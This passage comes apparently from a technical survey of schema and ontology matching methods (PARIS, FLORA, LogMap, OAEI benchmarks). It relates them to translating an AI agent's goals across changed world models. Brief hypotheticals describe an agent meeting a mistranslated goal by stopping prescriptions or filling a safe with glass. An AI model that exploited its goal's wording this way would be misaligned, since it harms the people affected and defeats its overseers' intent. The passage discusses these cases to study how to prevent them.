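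Kang and Naughton (2003), in *On Schema Matching with Opaque Column Names and Data Values*, proposed a method for cases in which neither the names nor the values help, so that comparing shared instances is also impossible. It compares the statistical dependencies among the columns of one table with those in the other. The measure is mutual information, which is the amount that one column's value reveals about another's:

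I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

H(X) is the entropy of column X, which measures in bits how unpredictable the column is. If each value x occurs with frequency p(x), then H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). H(X, Y) is the entropy of columns X and Y taken together.

A table of four employees shows how this works:

| Department | Building | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | North | Day |
| Sales | North | Night |
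| Legal | South | Day |
| Legal | South | Night |

Each column has two equally common values, so its entropy is 1 bit. The department determines the building, so the joint entropy of these two columns is also 1 bit, and their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Department and shift form four equally common combinations, so their joint entropy is 2 bits and their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Replacing every word with a code would not change these numbers, because they depend only on how often values occur together.

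The method calculates the mutual information between every pair of columns within each table. It then looks for the one-to-one matching of columns across the tables that makes the two sets of numbers most similar. Two tables of 20 columns each allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such matchings, so in practice a program starts with one and keeps swapping columns as long as the fit improves.

If another company's table had the same pattern in coded form, the method could identify the shift column because it does not depend on the others. It could not distinguish department from building, since swapping them leaves every number the same. A larger table might make them distinguishable, for instance if one department occupied two buildings.

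In *PRISMA*, Hellenberg, Mahling and colleagues (2025) reimplemented the method and tested it on databases they had encrypted differently, so that no names or values matched. They compared it with their own matcher, also called PRISMA, which uses the frequencies of values in each column and rules that hold for nearly all rows, such as "the class determines the teacher". The table gives average F-measures.

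| Data | Columns per table | Tasks | Kang and Naughton | PRISMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians | 20 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.850 |
| Customers | 22 | 36 | 0.604 | 0.667 |
| Various subjects | 4–9 | 7 | 0.592 | 0.694 |
| Chemical molecules | 23 | 36 | 0.232 | 0.352 |
| Film rentals (12–13 tables) | 2–18 | 18 | 0.113 | 0.458 |

Kang and Naughton's method matched all 20 columns of the musician data but only about five of the 23 columns of the chemical data. Random one-to-one guessing would get one right on average. Kang and Naughton designed the method for single tables, and its very low score on film rentals is partly due to how Hellenberg and colleagues adapted it. They matched every table in one database with every table in the other and pooled the results, which produced many false matches. PRISMA's scores somewhat overstate its accuracy, because its developers chose its settings on these same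 tasks.

Encryption did not change the scores of Kang and Naughton's method, but on the chemical data it lowered the score of EmbDI, a matcher that relies on shared values, from 0.836 to 0.024.

But structure did not work well by itself. When Hellenberg and colleagues made PRISMA ignore the frequencies of values and use only the graph, its F-measure was mostly below 0.2. Even the full program's score on film rentals fell from 0.57 when the two databases divided the same information among their tables in the same way to 0.34 when they divided it differently. This is a bad sign for translating goals, since a better world model is likely to organise its contents differently from the old one.

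Ties also inflated some programs' scores on the original single-table test data, where matching columns appeared in the same order in both tables. When several candidates tied, these programs, including PRISMA, tended to choose the column in the matching position, so they often got the right answer by accident. Their scores fell after the researchers shuffled the columns.

A few known matches can break ties more reliably. Tripathi and colleagues point out that two equally common diseases look alike if each is recorded only as a column of yes-or-no answers. But the two columns may relate differently to other columns, and these relationships often stay similar between hospitals even when the patients differ. For example, one hospital may treat more men than another, but the link between sex and height will be much the same in both. Once a person has matched a few columns, a program can identify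 others by how they relate to the matched ones.

Tripathi and colleagues' program also finds substitutes for columns that one database lacks. If a hospital does not record atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, the program can often infer it from a patient's medication. This is useful for filling gaps in research data, but it would be risky for translating goals. If the goal of reducing atrial fibrillation became one of reducing use of the medication, an agent could achieve it by stopping the prescriptions.

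### Records that only their neighbours identify

The OAEI's 2025 pharmacogenomics track tested whether current matchers can work without names. It uses 50,435 records of how genes affect people's responses to drugs. For example, one record might be that patients who take warfarin, a blood thinner, and have a certain version of the gene CYP2C9 may bleed. Semantic Web formats can link only two things at a time, so the record becomes a node with links to the drug, the gene and the effect. The node has no label, and Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues explain that its neighbours are the only information about it.

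Two records with the same drugs, genes and effects are identical. Many cases are less clear, because one record may omit a drug that the other lists, or list a gene where the other lists one version of that gene. Matchers must therefore distinguish five relations: identical, equivalent, more specific, more general and loosely related. The organisers set three tasks, using 10%, 50% and all of the records, and split the records in each task evenly between two ontologies.

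No system completed any of the three tasks. LogMap matched some of the drugs and genes but, as in 2024, none of the records. It matched the records once the organisers added labels to them, and changing the records' neighbours then made no difference to its output. OAEI concludes that LogMap appears to use only labels here.

Matcha, which had the best score on anatomy, ran out of memory on all three tasks. It matched unlabelled records in small samples with only two such records, but it used their neighbours erratically. Two symmetric links joined each record to its components. When the organisers removed one of these links from one record, Matcha stopped matching the two records, but when they removed both, it matched them again.

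## PARIS: matching by shared instances

The entities a record is linked to can identify it even if it has no name, but some identify it much better than others. Two records that share an e-mail address almost certainly describe the same person, but two that share only a city probably don't. *PARIS* (Suchanek, Abiteboul and Senellart, 2011) uses this difference to match knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts stored as links between entities. It aligns their instances, relations and classes together.

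### How well a relation identifies things

A fact in a knowledge graph has the form r(x, y). The relation r links a thing x to another thing, or to a literal such as a string, number or date. The functionality of a relation measures how close it comes to giving each x only one y:

fun(r) = (number of different x) / (number of facts r(x, y))

The inverse functionality measures how close each y comes to having only one x:

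fun⁻¹(r) = (number of different y) / (number of facts r(x, y))

Suppose a population register lists 1,000 people. Each has one birth date, so the functionality of "birth date" is 1, but there are only 250 different birth dates, so its inverse functionality is 0.25. Each person also has one identity number. These should all be different, but typing errors have left only 980 distinct numbers, so the inverse functionality is 0.98. A single duplicate would break a strict rule that no two people share a number, but it lowers the inverse functionality only slightly.

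### The probability that two records match

If both graphs use the same relations, PARIS estimates the probability that x and x′ are the same thing as

Pr(x ≡ x′) = 1 − ∏ (1 − fun⁻¹(r) × Pr(y ≡ y′))

The product covers every pair of facts r(x, y) and r(x′, y′). Each factor is the probability that one piece of evidence fails to establish a match, so the product is the probability that all of them fail. For literals, the original program sets Pr(y ≡ y′) to 1 if y and y′ are identical and 0 otherwise.

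Now suppose that a record in the register and a record in a hospital database share a birth date and an identity number. The birth date alone gives a probability of 0.25. Together they give

1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.98) = 1 − 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.985

Multiplying the factors assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which Suchanek and colleagues acknowledge is not true in practice. If both databases also listed each person's age, the formula would count the agreement on age as further evidence, although age follows from the birth date.

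The formula also ignores differing values. Two records with the same birth date but different identity numbers still get 0.25. Suchanek and colleagues tried a version that lowers the probability when values differ, but it removed every match in a set of restaurant records because most of the restaurants had small differences in format, such as "213/467-1108" in one source and "213-467-1108" in the other.

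### How relations and classes come in

Two databases rarely use the same relations. The register may have "birth date" where the hospital has "DOB", so PARIS also estimates Pr(r ⊆ r′), the probability that a relation r in one graph is contained in a relation r′ in the other. This is the share of r's facts that also hold for r′, counting only facts whose two ends both have a counterpart in the other graph. PARIS weights each fact by the current probability that its ends match.

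These estimates then feed back into the matching of instances. For each pair of facts r(x, y) and r′(x′, y′), the product now has two factors, one for each direction of containment:

(1 − Pr(r′ ⊆ r) × fun⁻¹(r) × Pr(y ≡ y′)) × (1 − Pr(r ⊆ r′) × fun⁻¹(r′) × Pr(y ≡ y′))

At the start, the program knows nothing about the relations and sets every containment probability to 0.1. If the hospital's relations have the same inverse functionalities as the register's, the two records from the example get

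1 − (1 − 0.098)² × (1 − 0.025)² ≈ 0.23

Records that share only a birth date get a probability of 0.05, which the program treats as zero because it is below 0.1. The remaining pairs have low probabilities but are mostly right, and the program uses them to compare the relations. If the matched people have the same identity numbers in both databases, the containment estimate for that relation is 1, because the low probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. With estimates of 1 for both relations, the records' probability in the second round is 1 − 0.02² × 0.75² ≈ 0.9998. This is higher than 0.985 because the formula now counts each shared value twice, once in each direction.

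The cancelling is probably why the initial value of 0.1 hardly matters. On the restaurant data, Suchanek and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.2 and got the same final probabilities. They could not prove that the method always converges, but in their experiments the matches stopped changing after two to four rounds.

PARIS matches classes only once, after the instance matches have stopped changing. The probability that class c is contained in class c′ is the share of c's instances that have a match in c′. PARIS does not use this result to revise the instance matches, because Suchanek and colleagues found that it helped little. One reason may be that one graph has a class of male singers where another records gender as a relation.

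### The original experiments

| Data | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (500 matches) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Restaurants (112 matches) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| YAGO and DBpedia | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| YAGO and IMDb | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The first two datasets come from the OAEI's 2010 campaign. Suchanek and colleagues renamed the relations and classes on one side, so the program could not rely on shared names to match them.

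YAGO and DBpedia are general knowledge graphs drawn largely from Wikipedia. YAGO has 2.8 million instances and DBpedia has 2.4 million, with 1.4 million shared between them. Both identify their instances by Wikipedia page, so the researchers used these identifiers as a reference alignment and hid them from PARIS. For instances with more than ten facts in DBpedia, precision rose to 0.97 and recall to 0.85.

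IMDb is a film database that does not derive from Wikipedia. Matching it to YAGO by labels alone gave a precision of 0.97 but a recall of only 0.70. PARIS's F-measure rose from 0.79 after its first round to 0.91 after its second, so the feedback from relations helped a great deal.

In some of the remaining errors, PARIS matched two different things described by nearly the same facts. It matched the series *King of the Royal Mounted* with *The Yukon Patrol*, a feature film made from it with the same cast and crew, and the 13-hour film *Out 1* with its four-hour version.

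PARIS matched relations with dissimilar names, such as YAGO's "graduatedFrom" and DBpedia's "almaMater". Most of its errors in matching relations between these two graphs were pairs that differ in meaning but usually have the same value, such as place of death and place of burial.

Classes were harder to match, and only 28% of the YAGO classes that PARIS placed under an IMDb class belonged there. Most people in YAGO are famous, and many have appeared in a film or documentary, so PARIS made "People from Central Java" a subclass of "actor".

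### Learning a shared space

From 2017, most new methods for matching instances used embeddings, as some text-based matchers also do. Training gives every entity in both graphs a list of numbers, which acts as its position in a space with many dimensions. In one common design, each relation is a step in this space, so taking the "is capital of" step from Madrid leads to a point near Spain. The two graphs would normally end up in unrelated positions, so training also uses a set of known matches and pulls the two members of each pair together. Entities with similar neighbours in their graphs should then lie close together too, and the program matches each remaining entity with the closest entity from the other graph.

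### The comparison with PARIS

Researchers published more than 50 of these methods in about five years, mostly without thoroughly comparing them with older ones. Leone, Huber and colleagues tested four of them against PARIS+, their own extension of PARIS, in *A Critical Re-evaluation of Neural Methods for Entity Alignment* (2022). PARIS+ uses known matches by giving both members of each pair the same artificial label. All the methods received 20% of the correct matches for training.

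The table shows F-measures for PARIS+ and three of the neural methods. BERT-INT uses BERT to compare text, RDGCN combines names with graph structure, and BootEA uses only the links between entities. Each dataset has 15,000 correct matches.

| Graphs | Entities without a counterpart | PARIS+ | BERT-INT | RDGCN | BootEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia and YAGO | none | 0.979 | 0.920 | 0.915 | 0.781 |
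| DBpedia and YAGO | about a quarter | 0.918 | 0.822 | 0.761 | 0.372 |
| DBpedia and Wikidata | none | 0.842 | 0.319 | 0.519 | 0.651 |
| DBpedia and Wikidata | about a quarter | 0.691 | 0.134 | 0.342 | 0.383 |

PARIS+ outperformed the other methods in every comparison. It was also the only method that finished on the complete graphs, where it scored 0.773 for DBpedia and YAGO and 0.722 for DBpedia and Wikidata.

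Earlier test sets usually gave every entity a counterpart, unlike real graphs. BootEA's precision on DBpedia and YAGO fell from 0.926 to 0.459 when about a quarter of entities had no counterpart. In the shared embedding space, every entity has a nearest neighbour even if it has no true counterpart, so a method has to learn when to reject that neighbour. PARIS scores a pair only if some evidence connects the two entities. The missing counterparts may not explain the whole drop in BootEA's precision, because Leone and colleagues also drew new samples and changed the final matching step for the neural methods.

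### The part played by names

Some earlier tests had accidentally revealed the correct matches through names. For example, the web addresses for Barack Obama in DBpedia and YAGO both end in "Barack_Obama". Leone and colleagues found that RDGCN used these addresses as if they were ordinary data, so they replaced them with meaningless codes in their new datasets.

PARIS+ depends on shared strings as well. In a version of the DBpedia and Wikidata test with all the entities' attributes, 9,978 of the 12,000 matches had at least one attribute with exactly the same value in both. PARIS+ found 9,898 of these easy matches and RDGCN found 7,884. That gap of 2,014 matches accounts for about 80% of the overall difference between them. RDGCN compares text better but looks at only one attribute, while PARIS+ compares them all.

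The original PARIS cannot start without attributes, because it has no equal literals. PARIS+ can start from its known matches, but its F-measure was only 0.476 for DBpedia and YAGO and 0.468 for DBpedia and Wikidata. It still beat BootEA, the best neural method in this test, by about ten points. Leone and colleagues attribute part of this lead to functionality. A small change that made BootEA consider functionality raised its F-measure by three points on another dataset.

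BERT-INT instead does better than PARIS when the text agrees in meaning but not in spelling. On English and Japanese data that shared no usable strings, PARIS+ scored 0.430 and BERT-INT 0.892. BERT-INT used written descriptions of each entity and scored zero without them. *Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods for Entity Alignment* (2022) reports an even larger gap on two film databases, IMDb and TMDb, whose literals are often written differently. PARIS had an F-measure of 0.155 there, while BERT-INT ranked the right candidate first in 99.7% of cases.

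Other tests favour PARIS when matching values are available. In *An Industry Evaluation of Embedding-based Entity Alignment* (2020), it scored 0.493 on two medical graphs, while the best of four embedding methods scored 0.307 with ideal training data and 0.179 with the kind a company would have. *A Benchmarking Study of Matching Algorithms for Knowledge Graph Entity Alignment* (2023) found that PARIS had the highest precision on every pair of graphs, but low recall where one graph had few relations and attributes. Even these tests may be too easy, since *Toward Practical Entity Alignment Method Design* (2023) argues that the graphs in the usual datasets overlap more than real ones and differ less in size and structure.

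### FLORA and language models

*FLORA* (Peng, Bonald and Suchanek, 2025), co-written by one of the designers of PARIS, aims to fix three weaknesses in the earlier method: PARIS has no proof that it converges, it compares strings only for exact equality, and it does poorly when no single relation identifies things well.

FLORA deals with the last of these by considering relations in combination. Suppose "birth date" has an inverse functionality of 0.25 and "family name" 0.1. PARIS treats them as separate evidence, so two records that share both get only 1 − 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.325 under the simpler formula. But very few people share both a birth date and a family name, so FLORA gives the combination a value close to 1. When Peng and colleagues switched off these combinations, the F-measure on a sparse DBpedia and Wikidata dataset fell from 0.893 to 0.721.

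FLORA compares strings with a small language model. Its matching scores can only rise from one round to the next and cannot exceed 1, so they are guaranteed to converge, but contrary evidence can never lower a score.

PARIS scored 0.824 on the sparse dataset. On a denser one, FLORA raised the F-measure from 0.897 to 0.962. FLORA can also output the evidence for a match so that a person can check it. For example, it matched DBpedia's Lady Gaga with Wikidata's entity Q19848 because both have the birth date 28 March 1986 and a link to the song "3-Way".

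Large language models have not made this approach obsolete in the published comparisons. LLM4EA, which gets its training pairs from a language model, scored 0.472 on the sparse dataset and 0.859 on the dense one. ChatEA, which uses a language model's background knowledge to describe entities, did slightly better than FLORA at matching the Chinese and English versions of DBpedia, ranking the right candidate first in 98.0% of cases compared with 97.6%. However, ChatEA needed known matches for training, while FLORA did not. Peng and colleagues published these figures in October 2025, so they do not cover the much stronger models of 2026.

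*A Survey of LM-Driven EA Methods* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) groups these methods by whether the language model helps prepare the data, compute the embeddings or make the alignment. Several methods from 2026 focus on choosing between candidates. *Debate to Align* uses a debate between several agents, and *EA-Agent* uses one agent that reasons in several steps. *HELEA* has a language model rerank the candidates and adds a benchmark of hard negatives, which are wrong candidates that closely resemble the right one.

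### The OAEI's knowledge graph track

The OAEI tests how well systems match instances and schemas together, using graphs made from eight fan-run wikis about subjects such as *Star Wars*, *Star Trek* and Marvel comics. Experts made the reference alignment for classes and relations. The reference matches for instances come from links that the wikis' own authors placed between pages, so they are incomplete.

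OAEI uses two simple baselines. One matches everything with the same label, and the other also uses alternative labels. The table gives the average F-measures that Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report for the five 2025 tasks.

| System | Classes | Relations | Instances | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DogMa | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| TIM | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Labels and alternative labels | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
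| Labels only | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| LogMap | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

DogMa and TIM were both new to the track. In DogMa, a language model briefly summarizes each entity from its description and links (Kardos, Vass and colleagues, 2025, *DogMa results for OAEI 2025*). The system then retrieves candidates and the model chooses among them, as in most matchers that use a language model. TIM works more like PARIS. It builds new matches from existing ones and their connections in the graph (Becker, Ngonga Ngomo and Sherif, 2025, *TIM Results for OAEI 2025*).

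DogMa leads by two points on instances, which make up nearly all of the overall score, while TIM leads by 11 points on classes. The improvement over the baselines is much larger for classes and relations than for instances. Fans who write about the same character usually use the same name, so matching labels alone finds most instances. LogMap returned no relations, possibly because the graphs do not declare their relations in the form it requires.

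FLORA did not enter the campaign, but Peng and colleagues ran it on two of the five tasks and report overall F-measures of 0.95 and 0.97. Both tasks were easier than average, since matching labels alone scores about 0.9 on them. FLORA lost some precision on the *Star Wars* task because it matched the relation "apprentice" with "padawan", the films' word for an apprentice, instead of "apprentices", the match given in the reference alignment.

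### What both sides must have in common

PARIS and its successors need two graphs that describe some of the same individuals. If a French register and a Japanese one have no people in common, there is no evidence for matching their relations and classes, even if the two schemas mean exactly the same thing. The method also needs some initial evidence, which can be equal or similar literals or a few known matches.

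The graphs must also represent facts in similar ways. Suchanek and colleagues explain that PARIS finds no match if one graph records a prize as a link between a person and an award, and the other treats the ceremony as an entity with its own winner, award and year. The same problem arises if one graph gives people's birthplaces as cities and the other as countries.

An agent that changes its world model can probably make the old and new models describe the same individuals by applying both to the same observations. Researchers similarly compare neural networks by correlating their activations on shared inputs. Differences in how the models divide up the world are harder to avoid. For example, the diamond system's old and new models might list the same stones, with the same weights and locations, and a matcher could pair these up. But the goal counts atoms, and the new model has no single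 item that corresponds to an atom.

PARIS compares classes only by the instances they share, so matching every stone correctly would not settle what "diamond" means in the new model either. If all the recorded diamonds are in one jeweller's safe, and the safe holds nothing else, "contents of the safe" fits the old class just as well as "crystal of carbon" does. If "diamond" were translated as "contents of the safe", the system could meet its goal by filling the safe with glass.

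## LogMap and web identity links: finding errors by their consequences

Shared instances could not rule out "contents of the safe" as a translation of "diamond", but an axiom might. Suppose the old ontology includes the axiom that no diamond is glass. If somebody puts a glass bead in the safe, the translation leads to a contradiction, because the bead would be both a diamond and not a diamond. A program can find such contradictions without a reference alignment by adding the proposed alignment to the two ontologies and working out what follows.

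### Two plausible correspondences that clash

Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2011), in *Logic-based assessment of the compatibility of UMLS ontology sources*, give an example that involves lymphokines, which are proteins that immune cells release as signals. The medical thesaurus UMLS links two classes in the anatomy ontology FMA to two in the National Cancer Institute's thesaurus (NCI):

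- "Protein" in FMA is the same as "Protein" in NCI.
- "Lymphokine" in FMA is the same as "Therapeutic Lymphokine" in NCI.

Each correspondence looks reasonable and would be harmless alone, but together they produce a contradiction. In FMA, every lymphokine is a protein. In NCI, every therapeutic lymphokine is a pharmacologic substance, and no pharmacologic substance is a protein. A lymphokine would therefore have to both be and not be a protein, so neither lymphokine class can have any members. Logicians call such a class unsatisfiable, and an alignment that produces one is incoherent.

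These statements can't all be true, but the contradiction doesn't show which one is false. The second correspondence may be wrong, because not every lymphokine is a treatment. Or NCI's "Protein" may be narrower than FMA's, because it leaves out proteins that doctors use as drugs. Or both correspondences may be right and NCI's axiom wrong, since some drugs, such as insulin, are proteins. Choosing between these explanations takes medical knowledge.

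### Consistency, conservativity and locality

Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues propose three principles for checking an alignment. The lymphokine example violates the consistency principle, which requires the merged ontology to have no contradictions or unsatisfiable classes.

The conservativity principle requires that an alignment create no new relationships between two classes of the same ontology, because its purpose is to connect the ontologies, not to redescribe the domain. UMLS matches "Joint structure" in the clinical terminology SNOMED with both "Joint" and "Set of joints" in FMA. Together, these matches imply that a joint is the same as a set of joints. That is not so in FMA, so at least one of the matches is probably wrong. This check takes little computation when an alignment contains only equivalences between named classes. A program looks for two classes in one ontology that share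 a counterpart in the other, then uses a reasoner to check whether they were already equivalent.

A conservativity violation is weaker evidence of an error than an unsatisfiable class. OAEI (2025) warns that the new relationship may be true but missing from the original ontology. Other violations are clearly mistakes, such as one in the 2025 conference track that related "record of attendance" to "city".

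Under the locality principle, if two classes correspond, the classes related to them probably correspond too. If the related classes don't correspond, the original correspondence may be wrong, the alignment may be incomplete, or the two ontologies may define the term differently. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues use this principle to choose which conflicting correspondences to delete. Their program gives each correspondence a confidence based on how many of the related classes also match, then deletes the set with the lowest total confidence that resolves every conflict. For example, UMLS links both "Upper extremity" and "Arm" in NCI to both "Upper limb" and "Arm" in FMA, and these four correspondences conflict. The program deletes the two crossed correspondences, which have confidences of 0.06 and 0.30, and keeps "Upper extremity" with "Upper limb" and "Arm" with "Arm".

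### How LogMap repairs an alignment

LogMap (Jiménez-Ruiz and Cuenca Grau, 2011) checks for consistency while matching. A full logical reasoner would be too slow for this, since one took almost 70 hours to process FMA and NCI merged through UMLS. To be faster, LogMap works out the class hierarchy of each ontology separately, then rewrites the hierarchies and the alignment as propositional Horn rules, which have the form "if A and B, then C".

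Their example involves smegma, a bodily secretion. LogMap has matched FMA's "Smegma" with NCI's "Smegma", and FMA's "Secretion" with NCI's "Cellular secretion", because the names agree. But FMA's secretion is a substance, while NCI's is the process by which a cell releases one. These are the relevant rules, with some intermediate steps left out:

- FMA: smegma → secretion
- NCI: smegma → gland fluid → anatomy
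- NCI: cellular secretion → transport process → biological process
- NCI: anatomy and biological process → false
- Alignment: smegma (FMA) ↔ smegma (NCI)
- Alignment: secretion (FMA) ↔ cellular secretion (NCI)

To test a class, LogMap assumes that something belongs to it and follows the rules. FMA's smegma leads through NCI's smegma to "anatomy", and through secretion and cellular secretion to "biological process". Together these trigger the rule that ends in "false", so the class is unsatisfiable. The time for each test grows linearly with the size of the rule set, so LogMap can test every class in a large ontology.

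LogMap then searches for the smallest repair. It treats each equivalence as two one-way rules and tries deleting one rule, then two, and so on until the contradiction disappears. Here one deletion is enough, either the rule from FMA's smegma to NCI's or the rule from FMA's secretion to NCI's cellular secretion. When several repairs are equally small, LogMap chooses the one with the lowest confidence, which it bases on how well the neighbours of the two classes match. It starts at the top of the hierarchy, where one deletion may fix many classes, because every subclass of an unsatisfiable class is also unsatisfiable.

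Deleting only one direction of an equivalence weakens "same as" to "narrower than" or "broader than". This keeps useful information when the weaker statement is true, but it can leave part of the error in place. If LogMap deletes the rule from secretion to cellular secretion, the reverse rule remains, which implies that every process of cellular secretion is a bodily substance, and none of the rules above contradicts this.

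The method has two other limits. Horn rules leave out part of the ontologies' logic, so LogMap can miss an unsatisfiable class, though it missed only one out of more than 600 when matching FMA and NCI. LogMap alternates between finding and repairing correspondences, and it can't delete one that survived an earlier round. A mistake that causes no contradiction at first can therefore force LogMap to delete a newer, correct correspondence later.

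### What logic found in UMLS

UMLS combines more than a hundred medical vocabularies. Its editors use string matching and expert review to assign a shared identifier to terms with the same meaning. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues treated each shared identifier as a statement of equivalence and used these to merge three of the ontologies, two at a time. None of the three had an unsatisfiable class on its own. The table shows the results for the 2009 version of UMLS.

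| Ontologies | Correspondences | Unsatisfiable classes | Correspondences removed | Unsatisfiable classes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMA and NCI | 3,024 | 5,015 | 570 (19%) | 2 |
| FMA and SNOMED | 9,072 | 16,764 | 4,077 (45%) | 44 |
| SNOMED and NCI | 19,622 | 76,025 | 13,358 (68%) | 0 |

For SNOMED and NCI, 76,025 classes became unsatisfiable, about a fifth of all the classes in the two ontologies. The number of wrong correspondences must be much smaller, since there were fewer than 20,000 in total and a single mistake near the top of a hierarchy can make everything below it unsatisfiable. Even so, expert review had clearly missed many conflicts that a program could find.

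The repair removed nearly all the unsatisfiable classes, but Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe it as rather aggressive. It enforced conservativity as well as consistency. They had not yet asked medical experts to judge the deletions, so the study doesn't show how many of the deleted correspondences were wrong.

In one of the remaining cases, all the correspondences were right. UMLS matches "Visceral pleura" (the membrane that covers the lungs), "Lung" and "Thoracic cavity" across FMA and NCI. In NCI, the visceral pleura is located in a lung, but it is also pleural tissue, which can only be located in the thoracic cavity. In FMA, a lung is material, a thoracic cavity is an immaterial space, and nothing can be both. When the ontologies are combined, the visceral pleura would have to be located in something both material and immaterial.

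Here the ontologies disagree about what "located in" allows, and the sensible repair is to change an axiom. A second program, ContentMap, lists possible repairs for a person to choose from. One repair it listed was to delete or modify NCI's axiom that pleural tissue can only be located in the thoracic cavity.

### Coherence in the 2025 conference track

The OAEI counts incoherent alignments in its conference track, which has 21 matching tasks. These are the 2025 results that Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report:

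| Matcher | F-measure | Incoherent alignments | Consistency violations | Conservativity violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.65 | 7 | 107 | 111 |
| LogMap | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Matcha | 0.63 | 9 | 115 | 90 |
| Agent-OM | 0.61 | 8 | 136 | 101 |
| MDMapper | 0.58 | 3 | 39 | 81 |
| LogMapLt | 0.56 | 3 | 18 | 97 |
| LSMatch | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

ALIN had the highest F-measure, but a third of its alignments were incoherent. LogMap had no incoherent alignments and scored only one point lower. It had higher precision than ALIN (0.76 against 0.62) but lower recall (0.56 against 0.68).

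F-measure doesn't measure this difference, which can matter a great deal in use. "Rejected paper" was one of the classes that matchers most often made unsatisfiable. A conference system that relied on such an alignment could not record a rejected paper without creating a contradiction. On the anatomy task, only four of the 11 systems produced a coherent alignment, and all four were versions of LogMap. Matcha had the best F-measure on that task, but its alignment was incoherent.

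LSMatch also produced a coherent alignment, but its recall was only 0.41. A matcher that returns few correspondences is less likely to create a contradiction, and an empty alignment is always coherent.

### Does repair delete correct correspondences?

Pesquita and colleagues objected in 2013 that repair can delete correct correspondences. In the case of the visceral pleura, for example, a program that can only delete correspondences would have to remove at least part of a correct one unless someone edited the axioms.

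Repair methods also differ greatly in how many correspondences they delete. LogMap's own repair of the UMLS correspondences between SNOMED and NCI removed about 1,300, roughly a tenth as many as the other method, partly because the other method enforces conservativity. In a test by OAEI (2012), LogMap and another repair program, Alcomo, repaired the same alignment between FMA and SNOMED, produced by the matcher ServOMap. LogMap removed about 2,640 correspondences and Alcomo about 829, and neither left any unsatisfiable classes. Most of LogMap's deletions were therefore unnecessary for coherence, though some of the deleted correspondences may still have been wrong.

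Jiménez-Ruiz and Cuenca Grau offer some evidence on the other side. When LogMap matched FMA with NCI, repair raised its precision from 0.767 to 0.811, while recall fell only from 0.843 to 0.840. But LogMap had also repaired the UMLS alignment used as the reference, so the two repairs were likely to make similar deletions. The mouse and human anatomy task is a fairer test, because its reference alignment needed no repair. On that task, LogMap's repair deleted two of 1,369 correspondences and raised precision from 0.917 to 0.918, with no loss of recall. This suggests that repair did no harm there, but also that there was little to repair.

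Another reply is that an incoherent alignment may be useless for logical reasoning, even if most of it is correct. Once an unsatisfiable class has a member, the merged ontology is contradictory, and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Pesquita's own group later developed a repair program. *Ontology Alignment Repair through Modularization and Confidence-Based Heuristics* says that the program uses Horn rules like LogMap's and that it too is incomplete.

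Both sides of this dispute need to distinguish coherence from correctness. A correct alignment can be incoherent if the ontologies disagree, and a coherent one can be wrong. For example, LogMap's repair did not stop it from matching the two unrelated "event" classes in the defence ontologies. A consistency check on a translated goal could reject a reading of "diamond" that nothing in the new model can satisfy, but it would accept both the reading that includes carbon-14 and the one that excludes it, because neither contradicts anything.

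The check also depends on axioms that rule things out. Without NCI's axiom that separates proteins from drugs, the two lymphokine correspondences would have passed. A world model that an AI system learns by itself may contain few or no explicit axioms of this kind.

### Identity links on the web

Many datasets on the Semantic Web also lack such axioms. Publishers connect their records with owl:sameAs, a relation in OWL, the web's standard ontology language. It means that two names refer to the same thing, so whatever is true of one is true of the other. The relation is transitive, so if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Anyone can publish such a link, and no central authority checks it.

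Raad, Beek and colleagues studied 558.9 million of these links, the largest collection at the time, in *Detecting Erroneous Identity Links on the Web Using Network Metrics* (2018). The links came from a 2015 crawl and connect about 180 million names. Following them from name to name divides the names into 49 million identity sets, each supposed to describe one thing. *Constructing and Cleaning Identity Graphs in the LOD Cloud* (Raad, Beek and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of implied identity statements at over 35 billion.

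About 64% of the sets contain only two names. The largest contains 177,794, including names for Bolivia, Dublin, Coca-Cola, Albert Einstein and the empty string. If every link were true, all these names would refer to the same thing.

### Finding bad links from the shape of the network

Since logic could not check most of these links, Raad and colleagues used only the pattern of the links themselves. They reasoned that names for the same thing should have many links to each other, and that a wrong link will often be one of very few between two groups. An existing method, the Louvain algorithm, first divides each identity set into communities, which are groups of names with many links inside the group and few to the rest. Each link then gets an error degree between 0 and 1. For a link inside a community, it is

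error degree = (1/w) × (1 − W / (n × (n − 1)))

Here n is the number of names in the community. The weight w is 2 if publishers have stated the link in both directions and 1 if they have stated it in only one, and W is the sum of the weights in the community. Suppose a community has four names, and its only links are one-way links from one name to each of the other three. W is then 3, and each link has an error degree of 1 − 3/12 = 0.75. If all four names had two-way links to each other, W would be 12 and each link's error degree would be 0.

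For a link between two communities of n and m names, the program uses 2 × n × m instead of n × (n − 1), and W is the total weight of the links between the two communities. A single one-way link between two communities of 100 names each gets a value of 1 − 1/20,000, which is almost 1.

Four of the researchers judged 200 links without knowing their error degrees. They could not decide on 91 because the names had too little description. Of the links they could judge, all 57 with an error degree of 0.4 or less were correct, and about 73% of the whole collection falls in that range. Seven of the 22 with an error degree above 0.8 were wrong. Four of ten were wrong in a further sample of links above 0.99, and 15 of 17 were wrong in another sample from the largest identity set.

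A low error degree is therefore good evidence that a link is correct, but a high one is much weaker evidence of an error, except in very large sets. Some correct links have a high error degree because few other links surround them. In the identity set for Barack Obama, one name linked to 161 others, mostly in one direction, and several of these correct links scored 0.9.

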